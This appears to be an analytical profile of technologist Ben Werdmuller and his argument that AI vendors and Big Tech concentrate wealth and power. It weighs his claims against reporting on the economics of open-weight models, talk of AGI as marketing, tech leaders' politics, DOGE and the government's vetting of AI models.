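# Ben Werdmuller on the concentration of power in AI companies and Big Tech

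## Who is Ben Werdmuller, and why does he judge technology by who gains power?

Ben Werdmuller is a technologist and writer who grew up in England, works in the United States, and has published on the web since 1998. He co-founded Elgg, an early social network with open-source code, which anyone may use and change, and later ran technology at two American newsrooms, The 19th and ProPublica. On his site, werd.io, he writes about the internet, media, society and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. He argues that AI, as companies now build and sell it, moves wealth and power to a few AI vendors, his usual term for firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He would prefer open technology that communities run themselves.

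That preference is much older than the AI boom, and a lot of it comes out of his working life.

### From Elgg to Stanford

Werdmuller and Dave Tosh, a PhD student in educational technology, started Elgg in a converted broom closet they shared at the University of Edinburgh. As Werdmuller tells it in *My first startup*, everybody hated the university's learning software, while people on blogs and LiveJournal were constantly teaching each other. They built a social network for learners on that model, tried unsuccessfully to give it to the university, and released it as open source. Volunteers and users translated it into more than 80 languages. Oxfam trained aid workers with it, Spain's anti-austerity movement used it, and the Canadian government ran it as a sort of intranet. Later, some bank executives invested a modest sum and wanted the company to build for hedge funds. Werdmuller, who by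 then was barely getting on with Tosh, left.

His next project, Known, was publishing software for people who want to keep their posts on their own site. In *Why the open social web matters now*, his October 2025 keynote to FediForum, a conference for builders of open social networks, he said Elgg had met a specific need in universities and spread from there. Known's supporters liked it for its values, but it "had real trouble building traction". His account is more believable because it is awkward for an advocate of values-led technology.

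Sifa ID's *Ben Werdmuller*, his online career profile, gives the dates of his later jobs. Medium, the blogging company, bought Known and employed him in 2016. He then spent about a year and a half choosing investments for Matter, an accelerator for media startups with a public mission, and backed 24 companies. He spent the next year at Unlock, a startup that built website memberships on the Ethereum blockchain, and then worked at a retirement-savings company. In March 2022 he became the first chief technology officer of The 19th, which covers gender, politics and policy. He joined ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, as a consultant in 2023 and was its senior director of technology from February 2024 to July 2026. Since September 2026 he has held a John S. Knight (JSK) Journalism Fellowship at Stanford. His thesis there, set out in *My next experiment* (2026), is that open community platforms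 can help news organizations build trust and loyalty.

Werdmuller says a question about technology's effects connects these jobs. He told Josh Kramer, who interviewed him for *Why incredible code isn't enough* (2026), that he wants technology to make the world "more informed and equal", and that he moved into news because so much technology now consolidates power and wealth. He was building Elgg while Mark Zuckerberg was building Facebook, and said of Zuckerberg, "He has a private island, and I don't," adding that he was okay with that.

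He also has a stake in what he recommends. According to *About Ben Werdmuller*, the biography on his site, he sits on the board of A New Social, a nonprofit whose first project was Bridgy Fed. When the group launched, he explained in *Hello, Social Web* (2024) that Bridgy Fed lets people on Mastodon and Bluesky talk to each other, although the two networks use different protocols. Mastodon and Bluesky are both part of what he calls the **open social web**, which consists of social networks built on shared protocols and designed so that people can connect across services and move between them. Someone with an account on one Mastodon server can follow a friend on another, much as a Gmail user can write to someone on Outlook. The **open web** is the wider category of sites and services built on standards that anyone may use without a company's permission. It includes a blog on the writer's own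 domain, which readers can reach with any browser and no platform can remove.

His seat on a nonprofit's board gives him no ownership stake, but his reputation and current research both depend on these networks succeeding, so his claims about how well they work need more checking than most. But not all his interests favor one side. He set up ProPublica's AI strategy and publicly welcomed two AI engineering fellows whom ProPublica took on through a program that Microsoft and OpenAI support.

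### How to read werd.io

The site mixes long essays with short comments on other people's articles, and most Fridays Werdmuller collects a handful of the comments in a roundup called *Notable links*. Some comments are very short, such as the sixteen-word *Building communities with software* from January 2006, but more often he links to a piece, quotes a paragraph and then responds. In the roundup of November 20, 2026, the blogger Cassidy Williams asks why so many small independent products are dying at once, and another blogger, Manuel Moreale, replies that the ones with sound businesses survive. Werdmuller then adds that some founders still need a little backing and that new ways of providing it are needed.

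Readers can easily credit him with words that aren't his in this format, most often headlines. His roundup of July 3, 2026, also titled *Notable links*, includes a comment under The Verge's headline about OpenAI delaying a model. The blog aggregator bubbles.town lists the same comment as a separate post under his own title, "Are frontier models really too dangerous?" So a headline in a roundup may not reflect his view, and the same argument may appear in more than one post.

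Approving paraphrases are harder to classify. In *Tech continues to be political* (2025), he wrote that every word of the web developer Miriam Suzanne's essay on AI had resonated with him, and he described AI as "an enclosure movement of culture and diversity". (Enclosure turns something people hold in common into private property that others must pay to use.) The wording is his, but he presents the idea as something he recognized in Suzanne's essay and gives no reasons of his own there, so it is best read as an endorsement.

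Werdmuller also writes his comments quickly. In the July 3 roundup, he admitted that an AI-generated news site, The Editorial, had fooled him that week with a false story about a would-be media empire that bought struggling newspapers and replaced their staff with AI. The story matched what he already feared, which may explain why he believed it. He then suggested that the site existed to plant propaganda in chatbots, but said he might be wrong. Comments like these are good evidence of his views but fairly weak evidence about the events he discusses.

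### The web as a struggle over power

He states the underlying view most fully in a March 2025 essay, *The web was always about redistribution of power. Let's bring that back*. The essay is a short history of the web, and at each stage he looks at who got to decide what other people could publish or hear.

Werdmuller starts in the early 1990s, when finding an audience meant getting past a small number of rich publishers and record labels that seldom resembled the public they served. The web let people publish words, music or art without their permission. But the people who could afford to publish on the early web, he writes, came from "a narrow, relatively wealthy demographic", and most others didn't want to learn HTML or pay for a domain name and hosting.

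His own story fits the concession rather well. In *It turns out I'm still excited about the web* (2024), Werdmuller recalls breaking in from Scotland "with no networks, wealth, or privilege to speak of". But he also had a computer science degree, and a mother who worked in telecoms and brought the internet home early. He lived rent-free in his parents' house while he wrote the first version of Elgg, and he acknowledges that this came at some cost to them.

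In Werdmuller's account, easy publishing platforms let millions of people publish, but through a few central services that became the new gatekeepers. These services tended toward monopoly as they grew. They took over "more and more slices of everyday life that used to be free", in his words, and the openness that had once spread opportunity now enriched a handful of owners.

Werdmuller overlooks a difference between publishers and Facebook. A 1990s publisher decided whether a writer appeared in print at all, while Facebook lets nearly anyone post and holds its power through ranking the posts, setting the rules and keeping the advertising money. The platforms therefore gave the power to speak to far more people than the early web did, even as they concentrated power over attention and income. The phrase "replacing publishers with Facebook" implies that power as a whole became as concentrated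 as before, but his case is much stronger for attention and money than for speech.

His next example is blockchain, which was meant to bring **decentralization** to money and ownership. Decentralization means spreading the running and control of a system over many independent parties. Mastodon is decentralized because many groups run their own servers, and if one goes down the others carry on. (Bluesky is less so, since one company still largely controls it.) Werdmuller thinks blockchain's promise was mostly an illusion, that its real attraction was escape from banking regulation, and that it "enriched very few, often at other people's expense". He gives it some credit for bringing decentralization to wider notice, which he thinks helped Mastodon and Bluesky, and for its work on building identity into the browser. Readers might have liked to know that he had spent a year as Unlock's first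 employee and wrote some of the Ethereum code himself, which he doesn't mention in the essay. That experience makes his criticism better informed than it looks.

The last example is AI, the newest technology that vendors sell as empowering but whose gains, in Werdmuller's view, go to people who already have plenty.

Werdmuller insists that none of this was inevitable. He blames particular choices: business models that aimed at monopoly, technology designed for centralization, and a habit of extracting value where companies could have created it. This is the weakest part of his history, because he has just said that most people needed somebody else to do the hosting, which made centralization hard to avoid. They also needed to be where their friends were. He had described that problem years earlier, joking that anyone who moved completely from Facebook to Mastodon might never get another dinner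 invitation. The best reply on his behalf is that shared protocols reduce the need for everyone to use the same service. Email users can reach each other through different providers, and social networks could have worked that way. But enough people might not have used them, and Known is a discouraging precedent.

He also doesn't think protocols alone determine who gains power. In *Growing the open social web* (2026), a position statement for a FediForum workshop, he warned his own side against becoming another set of gatekeepers and argued that the protocols' value depends on communities outside the United States and Europe sharing ownership of them.

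### The same worry in 2018

Werdmuller was criticizing the power of internet companies before the current AI chatbots existed. In July 2018 he published *The Unbearable Monopolization of Being*, about subscriptions and platforms. He argued that every internet business wants to own its space. Uber, for example, wants to be the ride service, and Google wants to be how people search. In his account, each company takes an activity that used to be free or shared and charges for it. He compared this to the enclosure of common land, and predicted that people would grow sick of living in a "monopoly stack", where they must pay rent to a growing set of private companies to get through the day.

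Back then, Werdmuller worried mainly about the cost of living, the loss of ownership and the opportunities for surveillance, and said little about people's work. He was also more hopeful, and wrote of collaborative, open platforms that "it's coming". In a one-sentence post from 2021 he returned to the theme, calling for technology in the public interest so that "a small handful of privately-run silos" would not hoard data, wealth and power. By February 2025 he was describing his own outlook as a fringe feeling. He has held the same view of the problem for years, with varying confidence in the solution.

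### "Tech" and "the web"

Werdmuller distinguishes "tech" from "the web", which lets him attack the industry he has spent his life in. He discussed the distinction in a comment on Suzanne, who had written that "tech" was always a vague label, useful for dodging regulation while starting an unlicensed taxi company, whereas the web was a "weird little project" for sharing research. Werdmuller had made a similar contrast a few months before, in *It turns out I'm still excited about the web*. He wrote that Silicon Valley and its venture capital grew out of defense technology. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau built the web at CERN, the European physics laboratory, to serve academic learning, and CERN gave it away as an open standard.

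This history is too neat. The web runs on the internet, which descends from a network that the US Defense Department funded. He also says big money arrived with Facebook, which he calls the first web company to reach a billion-dollar valuation, but Yahoo and Amazon were both worth billions in the 1990s. Commerce reached the web much earlier than he suggests, during the years he remembers most fondly.

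His distinction between the web and tech works better as a statement of values, since Facebook is a website and he files it under tech. He uses "the web" to mean people publishing and meeting without needing anyone's permission, and in *My first startup* he writes that this, "not protocols or code", is the part of the internet he cares about. The distinction risks being circular. If whatever spreads power counts as the web and whatever concentrates it counts as tech, then the web redistributes power by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. He mostly avoids this problem in the March 2025 essay, where he describes the web itself going bad.

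Werdmuller can use these values to test almost anything. On November 6, 2026, in *Notable links*, he discussed a Washington Post report on the Ballot Brief, a website designed to influence what chatbots tell people about elections. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. Werdmuller was struck that one man, a former marketing chief at Rumble, controls the site, and that he had gained outsize influence through the chatbots over what voters read. Werdmuller describes Rumble, a video service, as far-right.

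Werdmuller applies the test to the models too. In the July 3 roundup, responding to reports that the Trump administration had held up new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, he worried that the delay gave the government a chance to shape the models' answers. He had no evidence that it had done so. He argued that the only way to prove it hadn't was to "open source not just the models but the training process".

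That asks for more than **open weights**, the release of a trained model's numerical parameters so that others can run and adapt it. Meta released its Llama models this way but did not release the training data. **Open-source AI** is a stricter standard that also covers what an outsider needs to study and rebuild the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights. With only the weights, a researcher can test how a model behaves but cannot see what went into it, so the stricter standard fits Werdmuller's worry better. It would still not quite give him the proof he wants, because few people outside the big companies can afford the computing power to retrain a large model.

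## How does he think AI moves wealth and power to a few companies?

Werdmuller makes most of his economic case against AI in a few paragraphs of *The web was always about redistribution of power. Let's bring that back*. He argues that AI vendors build their models from other people's unpaid work and that wealthy companies keep the productivity gains. In other posts, he worries about how much the vendors control what people read and how much they learn about their users. He also accuses them of using talk of world-changing AI to win contracts. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

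### Unpaid work

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of which its makers copied from the web. Werdmuller objects that the artists, writers and researchers who produced it earned relatively little to begin with and got nothing for this use, while a small handful of vendors sign deals worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He had made the same point in 2024, in a comment on the technology writer Molly White, where he said that the people whose work companies take are often "living on a shoestring". (The comment is in a long run of links on his site that opens with *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down*.)

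He objects to companies copying work into a training set outside its license and without the author's knowledge, but he doesn't object to every bot. In the same comment, he wrote that a chatbot is acting for a human when it fetches a page because someone has just asked it a question, and that perhaps sites should treat it like a browser. When the AI search company Perplexity offered publishers a share of its advertising revenue that year, he responded, "More, please."

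In *Evaluating AI*, a guide he published in the summer of 2025, Werdmuller doubts that the courts will fix this, since independent artists can't afford to sue the way big publishers and authors with representation can. Class actions partly solve that problem. A settlement like the one Anthropic reached with book authors can pay writers who could never have sued alone, though only if the suit covers their books.

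All of this may be unfair, but it doesn't necessarily concentrate power. Any company can copy the open web, and the Allen Institute for AI also trained its OLMo models largely on web text. Data gives a company lasting power when competitors can't get it. Werdmuller gives the examples of YouTube, which supplies Google with training material for its video models, and X, which does the same for Elon Musk's xAI. If the law made vendors pay for everything they train on, the biggest might even gain, because they could best afford the licenses.

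### Who keeps the productivity gains?

His main example in the March 2025 essay is Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. Benioff had said that the company would add no software engineers in 2025 because AI had made its engineering teams more than 30 percent more productive. Werdmuller uses this to defend a claim he attributes only to "one commenter", that AI's underlying purpose is to allow "wealth to access skill" while cutting skilled people off from wealth.

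Agentforce, the AI tool Benioff credited, is a Salesforce product, so he was also advertising it. Werdmuller had encountered a similar claim in 2024, when Amazon's chief executive said the company's coding assistant had saved 4,500 developer-years of work. Werdmuller called the savings "obviously real", then linked approvingly to the blogger tante, who pointed out that Amazon's figures promote Amazon's tools. Benioff's 30 percent figure warrants the same skepticism. Even if it is accurate, it shows that one company planned to get more out of its existing engineers, but not what it paid them.

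Manton Reece, who runs the blogging service Micro.blog, replied the same day in *Can we like both the open web and AI?* He loved much of the essay but disagreed that the gains were going to a small number of wealthy companies. He expected that AI was helping many one- or two-person companies, some of them barely profitable. He also thought it could improve education and help people who aren't fluent in English, and he saw no conflict between AI and the open web. A year later, Mike Masnick was even more hopeful in Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* (2026).

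Neither Werdmuller nor Reece had data, and they may both be right about the people they have in mind. Someone who works alone keeps the time AI saves, while Salesforce decides what an engineer there gets for doing 30 percent more work. So the gains tend to go to business owners, including the many who own small businesses. Werdmuller's claim is therefore stronger when applied to employers and employees than to a few rich companies and everybody else.

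By February 2026 he was experimenting with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *Good vibes, bad vendors*, which he wrote with small newsroom and nonprofit teams in mind, he concludes, "It works." He says AI coding tools had needed constant babysitting six months earlier. He calls the change "a giant relief" for developers like him, who care more about getting something to users than about writing the code. This brings him somewhat closer to Reece's view, since small newsrooms aren't wealthy either.

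But he also worries that AI is reversing a trend in developers' tools. For decades, he writes, these tools had been getting cheaper and more open, until people could run them on their own machines and change them as they liked. Claude Code and its main rivals are proprietary services that run through their vendors. Based on his own experiments and what friends told him, Werdmuller thinks an engineer who relies on Claude Code every day will probably spend hundreds of dollars a week. He also cites a study in Harvard Business Review that found AI intensified people's work and put them at risk of burnout, and he can imagine managers using the threat of replacement to hold down salaries. These arguments are better than the Benioff quotation because they explain how an employer could end up with most of the gains even when the tool helps the worker.

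He also worries about how engineers are trained. Engineers learn judgment from things going wrong, and AI hides most of those failures from beginners. If companies do nothing, he expects fewer and fewer people to be able to do the work without AI.

### What people read, and what chatbots learn about them

In July 2025, just after Musk announced an improved version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, it told a user that Jewish executives dominate the major Hollywood studios and influence their films with progressive ideas. In *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, Werdmuller treats this as an extreme case of a general problem. A chatbot's owner decides what goes into its training and how it should respond, yet its answers appear objective. He argues that as more people learn about the world through chatbots, the owners "will control our prevailing narratives". He says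 the same power dynamics exist at every AI company, though all his examples in the piece are from Grok.

Vendors do control their models' answers, but less completely than he suggests. In June 2026 he himself linked to a 404 Media report, under the title *All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words*. According to the research it described, a 13-word snippet on a site like Reddit is often enough to manipulate the AI behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Outsiders can evidently influence some of a model's answers, although its owners can influence all of them at once.

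In May 2026, Werdmuller called AI vendors the "new new gatekeepers" in *AI may be the new gatekeepers*, a comment on a presentation by New_ Public, a group that works on healthier online spaces. He expects the vendors to dominate how people learn about the world, but thinks they may not dominate how people connect with each other.

Vendors also want access to data inside businesses because it makes their products more useful, he explains in *Evaluating AI*. A company may supply this data without knowing it. If its staff use the AI features in Slack or Notion, their text may go to OpenAI or Anthropic, even though the company never signed an agreement with either. A promise not to train on that text solves only half the problem, he says, because the text still reaches the vendor's servers. By October 2026 Werdmuller was more worried about personal details, and he warned in the title of a post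 that month that ChatGPT would be a poor steward of the power it gets from knowing so much about its users.

Those memories could also make a chatbot harder to leave. Someone who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about their health and job would have to start again with Claude unless they could transfer that history.

### If the models have no moat, who has the power?

That possibility fits badly with an argument he had made over the summer in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, a comment on a Verge article about new models from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba. A **moat** is whatever keeps a company's customers from leaving for a competitor, and Werdmuller thinks AI models barely have one. Someone can use ChatGPT today and Claude tomorrow. A program that uses one vendor's model can send the same prompts to another's after a small change in the code. He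 thinks customers stay because of what vendors sell around the model to large organizations, such as contracts and connections to the customers' internal systems.

He then explains why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. US export controls limit the advanced chips they can buy, and regulations keep certain kinds of data off Chinese servers. The companies have enough chips to train a model but can't easily run it for customers worldwide, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If they release the weights, other people can run the model on their own chips, wherever the data has to stay. This lets the Chinese companies reach users they couldn't otherwise serve and pushes down the price of what American vendors sell. Werdmuller concludes that the closed American strategy is "doomed to failure". He also thinks AI spending will clearly collapse, and that this will do severe damage because the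 US economy depends on it so much.

Moonshot had just illustrated the part about chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July, but still planned to give the weights away. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that limited computing makes open weights more attractive but doesn't fully explain why companies release them. Meta released Llama's weights in 2023, when export controls weren't keeping chips from it. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted*, are closer to Werdmuller and say that US policy forced the Chinese companies to release their weights.

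The gap between open and closed models has become small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. The leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, so these figures understate their lead.

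A lead of three months may not be worth much. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who says that labs recover a significant fraction of a top model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Most customers may not need the leading model. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, and that most corporate work doesn't require the smartest model. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch, so its rankings probably overstate the shift. The closed vendors are also competing hard with each other. Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and that both companies had cut a fifth off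 the price of their previous model.

Werdmuller is mostly right about the moat. "Losing" is harder to defend, because customers are still paying the American vendors a great deal. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. These results are hard to reconcile with his statement in February that AI vendors sell below cost and have struggled to show credibly how they could become profitable. OpenAI fits his description much better. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion,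 more than its revenue.

Companies with interchangeable products usually have to cut their prices, which benefits their customers. So if models are this easy to swap, it's not obvious how the vendors could hoard wealth or power. But the lack of a moat only makes it easier to switch vendors, and customers may have very few to choose from. A newsroom can move from OpenAI to Anthropic in an afternoon and still depend on a company it can't influence.

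Werdmuller comes close to this point in two passages of *Good vibes, bad vendors* that seem to contradict each other. He writes that coding tools get harder to move away from the longer people rely on them. Later he says that, for now, "no AI vendor can lock you into their services", because source code is plain text that any tool can read. Both can be true if engineers can take their code to any vendor's tool but have forgotten how to work without AI. Their organization could then change vendors freely but would still have to buy from one of them.

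The cost of computing keeps the number of vendors small. Shao and Graylin expect capital spending by the big American technology companies to reach $1 trillion. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic alone had disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Open weights don't remove this cost. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each they would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good laptop has. Werdmuller concedes in *Good vibes, bad vendors* that most smaller organizations can't afford the hardware for local coding models. Shao and Graylin say that most users don't want to host a model anyway, so they pay somebody else to do it. So when Moonshot publishes its weights, OpenAI loses some of its power over prices, and the companies that own data centers get more business.

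Distribution matters at least as much. In *The Web As Platform*, Battelle described in September how Google added AI Mode, a chatbot, to its search engine in 2026, and more than a billion people started using it almost overnight. Those people were already on Google's site, so Google didn't need a better model to win them away from ChatGPT. Contracts can work the same way, since a company that already buys its email and cloud storage from Microsoft may find it simplest to buy AI there too.

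If the "small handful of vendors" in the March 2025 essay means OpenAI and Anthropic, it is slightly the wrong target. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own the computing infrastructure and already have the customers, so they could do well even if models became a cheap commodity. Werdmuller made part of this point in *Evaluating AI*, where he wrote that Microsoft and Amazon want to be the infrastructure providers.

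### Is talk of superintelligence just marketing?

In *Move fast and break democracy*, a February 2025 essay mostly about the Trump administration, Werdmuller wrote that AI vendors had been following a "marketing playbook". He said they talked about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that might kill humanity or leave it behind, hoping the awe would bring in contracts and subscribers whether or not the technology was that powerful. As evidence, he cited the definition of AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on, which he said just meant reaching $100 billion in revenue and "wasn't tied to capabilities around reasoning".

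The original reporting doesn't support this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's December 2024 story, which described the threshold in terms of profits rather than revenue. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That is a far higher bar than revenue for a company that still loses more than it takes in. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that, according to the same reporting, the definition also included a test of capability, since the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

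The definition also had a practical purpose, which was to settle when Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology. Two companies dividing up money need something they can measure, such as profit. They gave the decision to an expert panel in October 2025, and the clause seems to have been dropped altogether in April 2026. The contract shows that OpenAI was willing to put a dollar figure on AGI, which is a fair criticism of a company that says it is building AGI for everyone, but it is poor evidence that the people at OpenAI didn't believe what they were saying.

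Werdmuller repeated the charge in *Evaluating AI*, where he called the claim that AI will become superintelligent and remake society "pure marketing". He advised readers to ignore forecasts and judge the tools by what they can do today. That is sensible advice for someone about to sign a contract, but such judgments soon go out of date. Anyone who had judged AI coding tools this way in the summer of 2025 would have been unprepared for February 2026, when Werdmuller found that they worked. Even then, he cited research suggesting that language models had already passed their peak.

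Mathematical results from later in 2026 contradicted that suggestion. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of computation. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) described it in *The Mathocalypse*. The proof came with a version that a computer can check, and that check doesn't depend on anyone's marketing. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. These results don't show that AI can do most human jobs, let alone that it will kill anyone, but they do rule out the idea that vendors were promoting awe of AI with little to justify it.

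Werdmuller has a point that the warnings were also very good publicity. A warning can be true and sincere and still help a vendor, because customers can conclude that dangerous technology must be powerful. To show that the warnings were only marketing, he would need evidence that the vendors didn't believe them, or that nobody without a product to sell agreed. Geoffrey Hinton has been giving similar warnings since he left Google in 2023.

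His version from June 2026 is more careful. In *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, his comment on the models that the Trump administration had held up, he worried, among other things, that the delay amounted to "great marketing for these vendors". He didn't say that the vendors had arranged it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the government had asked OpenAI to stagger its release so that safety evaluations could come first. The delay also cost the vendors money if Ball is right that labs earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months, though a vendor might still gain overall.

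Werdmuller can make his case about power without the marketing claim, and the claim weakens that case because if AI were mostly hype, it wouldn't matter much who owned it.

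## How does he connect AI companies and tech leaders with right-wing politics?

Werdmuller says that some of the industry's leaders hold anti-democratic views, that the Trump administration has used the methods of fast-growing startups to get around the law, and that AI in its present form reflects a "fascist mindset". These are separate accusations, and each needs its own evidence, because a chief executive with anti-democratic views may sell harmless software, and an official can copy Uber's tactics without having a theory of how the state should work.

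### What the leaders believe

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a 5,000-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) described it as a defense of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism that ends with a list of enemies. The list includes risk management, sustainability and tech ethics. Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

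Within days, Werdmuller (2023) called Andreessen's manifesto "ludicrous" and "cynical" in *Everything Looks Like A Nail*. Most of the post is a quotation from the writer Ed Zitron, who complained that Andreessen's only real suggestion was that regulation and social justice are bad and growth is good. Werdmuller added, "Exactly." He accused Andreessen of bad faith but didn't call him anti-democratic. The manifesto would have been weak evidence for that, since plenty of voters want less regulation and Andreessen complained that experts are "unelected, and unaccountable".

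He was much harsher about Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armies and other government agencies. On April 18, 2026, the company posted a summary of *The Technological Republic*, a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and his legal counsel, Nicholas Zamiska. In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Werdmuller wrote that the summary revealed an "anti-democratic, pro-fascist ideology". By his account, Karp thinks Silicon Valley has a duty to make weapons for the country, wants Germany and Japan to rearm, and asks for people to be more tolerant of billionaires and less tolerant of other cultures. Werdmuller points out that Karp sells the kind of AI weapons he calls inevitable.

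Much of this is nationalist and militarist, which isn't the same as anti-democratic. Germany's elected governments, for example, have been rearming since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The better argument in the post comes from Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, whom Werdmuller quotes. Higgins points to Karp's claim that some cultures produce wonders while others are "regressive and harmful". He argues that someone who accepts that ranking will investigate enemies rigorously and go easy on allies, so the public loses a check on its own side. That is a danger to democracy, though it falls well short of fascism. Moynihan, in *Power without accountability*, also attacks the manifesto but says he is sympathetic to some of its points.

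The evidence about Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, is more direct. Byline Times' *Decoding the Technofascist Tendency in Palantir's Manifesto* (2026) quotes his 2009 statement, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." So at least one powerful person in the industry has publicly said roughly what Werdmuller accuses its leaders of thinking. This doesn't show that Karp agrees, and Karp donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign. Werdmuller still extends his verdict to Palantir's associates and to "companies like it", naming the weapons maker Anduril, without quoting anyone there.

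### A "fascist mindset" in AI itself

In his February 2025 post endorsing Miriam Suzanne's essay, Werdmuller wrote that "AI as it currently manifests reflects a kind of fascist mindset in itself". He explained this as a handful of vendors enclosing culture and diversity.

Werdmuller's claim is close to one that Suzanne (2025) quotes from Cassandra Granade. Granade sees AI marketing as a kind of fascism "to the extent that" it is an attempt to enclose culture, and so to concentrate political power. Werdmuller makes the claim about AI itself, without that condition.

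The argument seems to combine his complaints about unpaid work and about vendors' control over what people read. Vendors fence off a shared culture, sell it back to the public and gain political influence in the process. The argument also concerns diversity, because models favor whatever is common in their training data. Suzanne quotes the developer Ben Myers, who says these tools are "sanding away the unusual".

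Enclosure is a useful but imperfect comparison, because a villager could no longer graze a cow on a common once it was fenced off, while a blog post stays online after OpenAI copies it. The blog's author may still lose readers and income if people ask ChatGPT instead of visiting the blog.

Connecting enclosure to fascism is harder. Fascism usually means dictatorship, extreme nationalism and the violent suppression of opponents, and a company can dominate culture without any of these. The publishers and record labels of the early 1990s controlled what people read and heard, as Werdmuller complains, but they weren't fascist. Suzanne offers a connection that his short post leaves out, arguing that the people selling AI are eager to join an authoritarian movement and that they designed their products to exploit workers and the public. Suzanne concedes in a footnote that some of the billionaires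 are probably in it mainly for the money, and says this makes little difference to how the moment feels, but it matters a lot to whether the technology carries an ideology.

I put the most weight on the words "as it currently manifests". A year later Werdmuller was using Claude Code with some relief, which would be odd if he thought language models were fascist no matter who owned them.

### Uber's methods inside the government

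The argument in *Move fast and break democracy* depends much less on what anyone believes. Werdmuller begins with Uber, which launched in many cities where its service was illegal. The company used a tool called Greyball to tag users it suspected of collecting evidence for the authorities. Those users saw fake cars in the app, and any driver they managed to book soon canceled. By the time officials could make a case, so many people relied on Uber that cities gave in or negotiated.

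In February 2025 he saw the same thing in Washington. DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had taken over the US Digital Service and was sending very young staff into agencies to access personal data and change source code. Werdmuller considered this plainly illegal and called it "governance as a high-growth startup", in which breaking rules was the whole strategy. He expected somebody to eventually stop or restrict DOGE, but only after it had altered the code, exposed the data and deprived services of money.

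He also thought too many critics focused on Musk. He wrote that the same conduct would be "heinous" even if elected officials had done it in good faith, so "the core problem is the acts, not the man". This is a better standard than the one he applies to Karp, because a court can establish what DOGE did without knowing what Musk believes.

He was wrong about how quickly the courts would act. That same month a federal judge in New York barred DOGE staff from the Treasury's payment records, and in March a judge in Maryland barred them from Social Security records that identified individuals. Uber's regulators took years to impose similar limits. But the Supreme Court lifted the Social Security order in June. Another Maryland judge ruled in March that DOGE had probably violated the Constitution in dismantling USAID, the foreign aid agency. An appeals court suspended that ruling within two weeks,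 and USAID stopped operating on July 1.

His prediction came true in some important cases, though for a different reason. Judges moved quickly, but higher courts then let DOGE carry on. Some of the harm was also hard to reverse, as he had warned. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in a court filing that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved.

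The comparison with Uber is weak in other ways. Uber hid from the government, while DOGE had the president's backing. Uber also lasted because passengers liked it, and DOGE never had similar public support. Musk left at the end of May 2025, and by November the head of the federal personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body. Still, the Supreme Court gave DOGE access to Social Security records a week after Musk left, which somewhat supports Werdmuller's point about the acts and the man.

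### Vetting new models

By June 2026 Werdmuller was also worried about government pressure on AI vendors. The Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them. Citing security, two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that customers would need government clearance.

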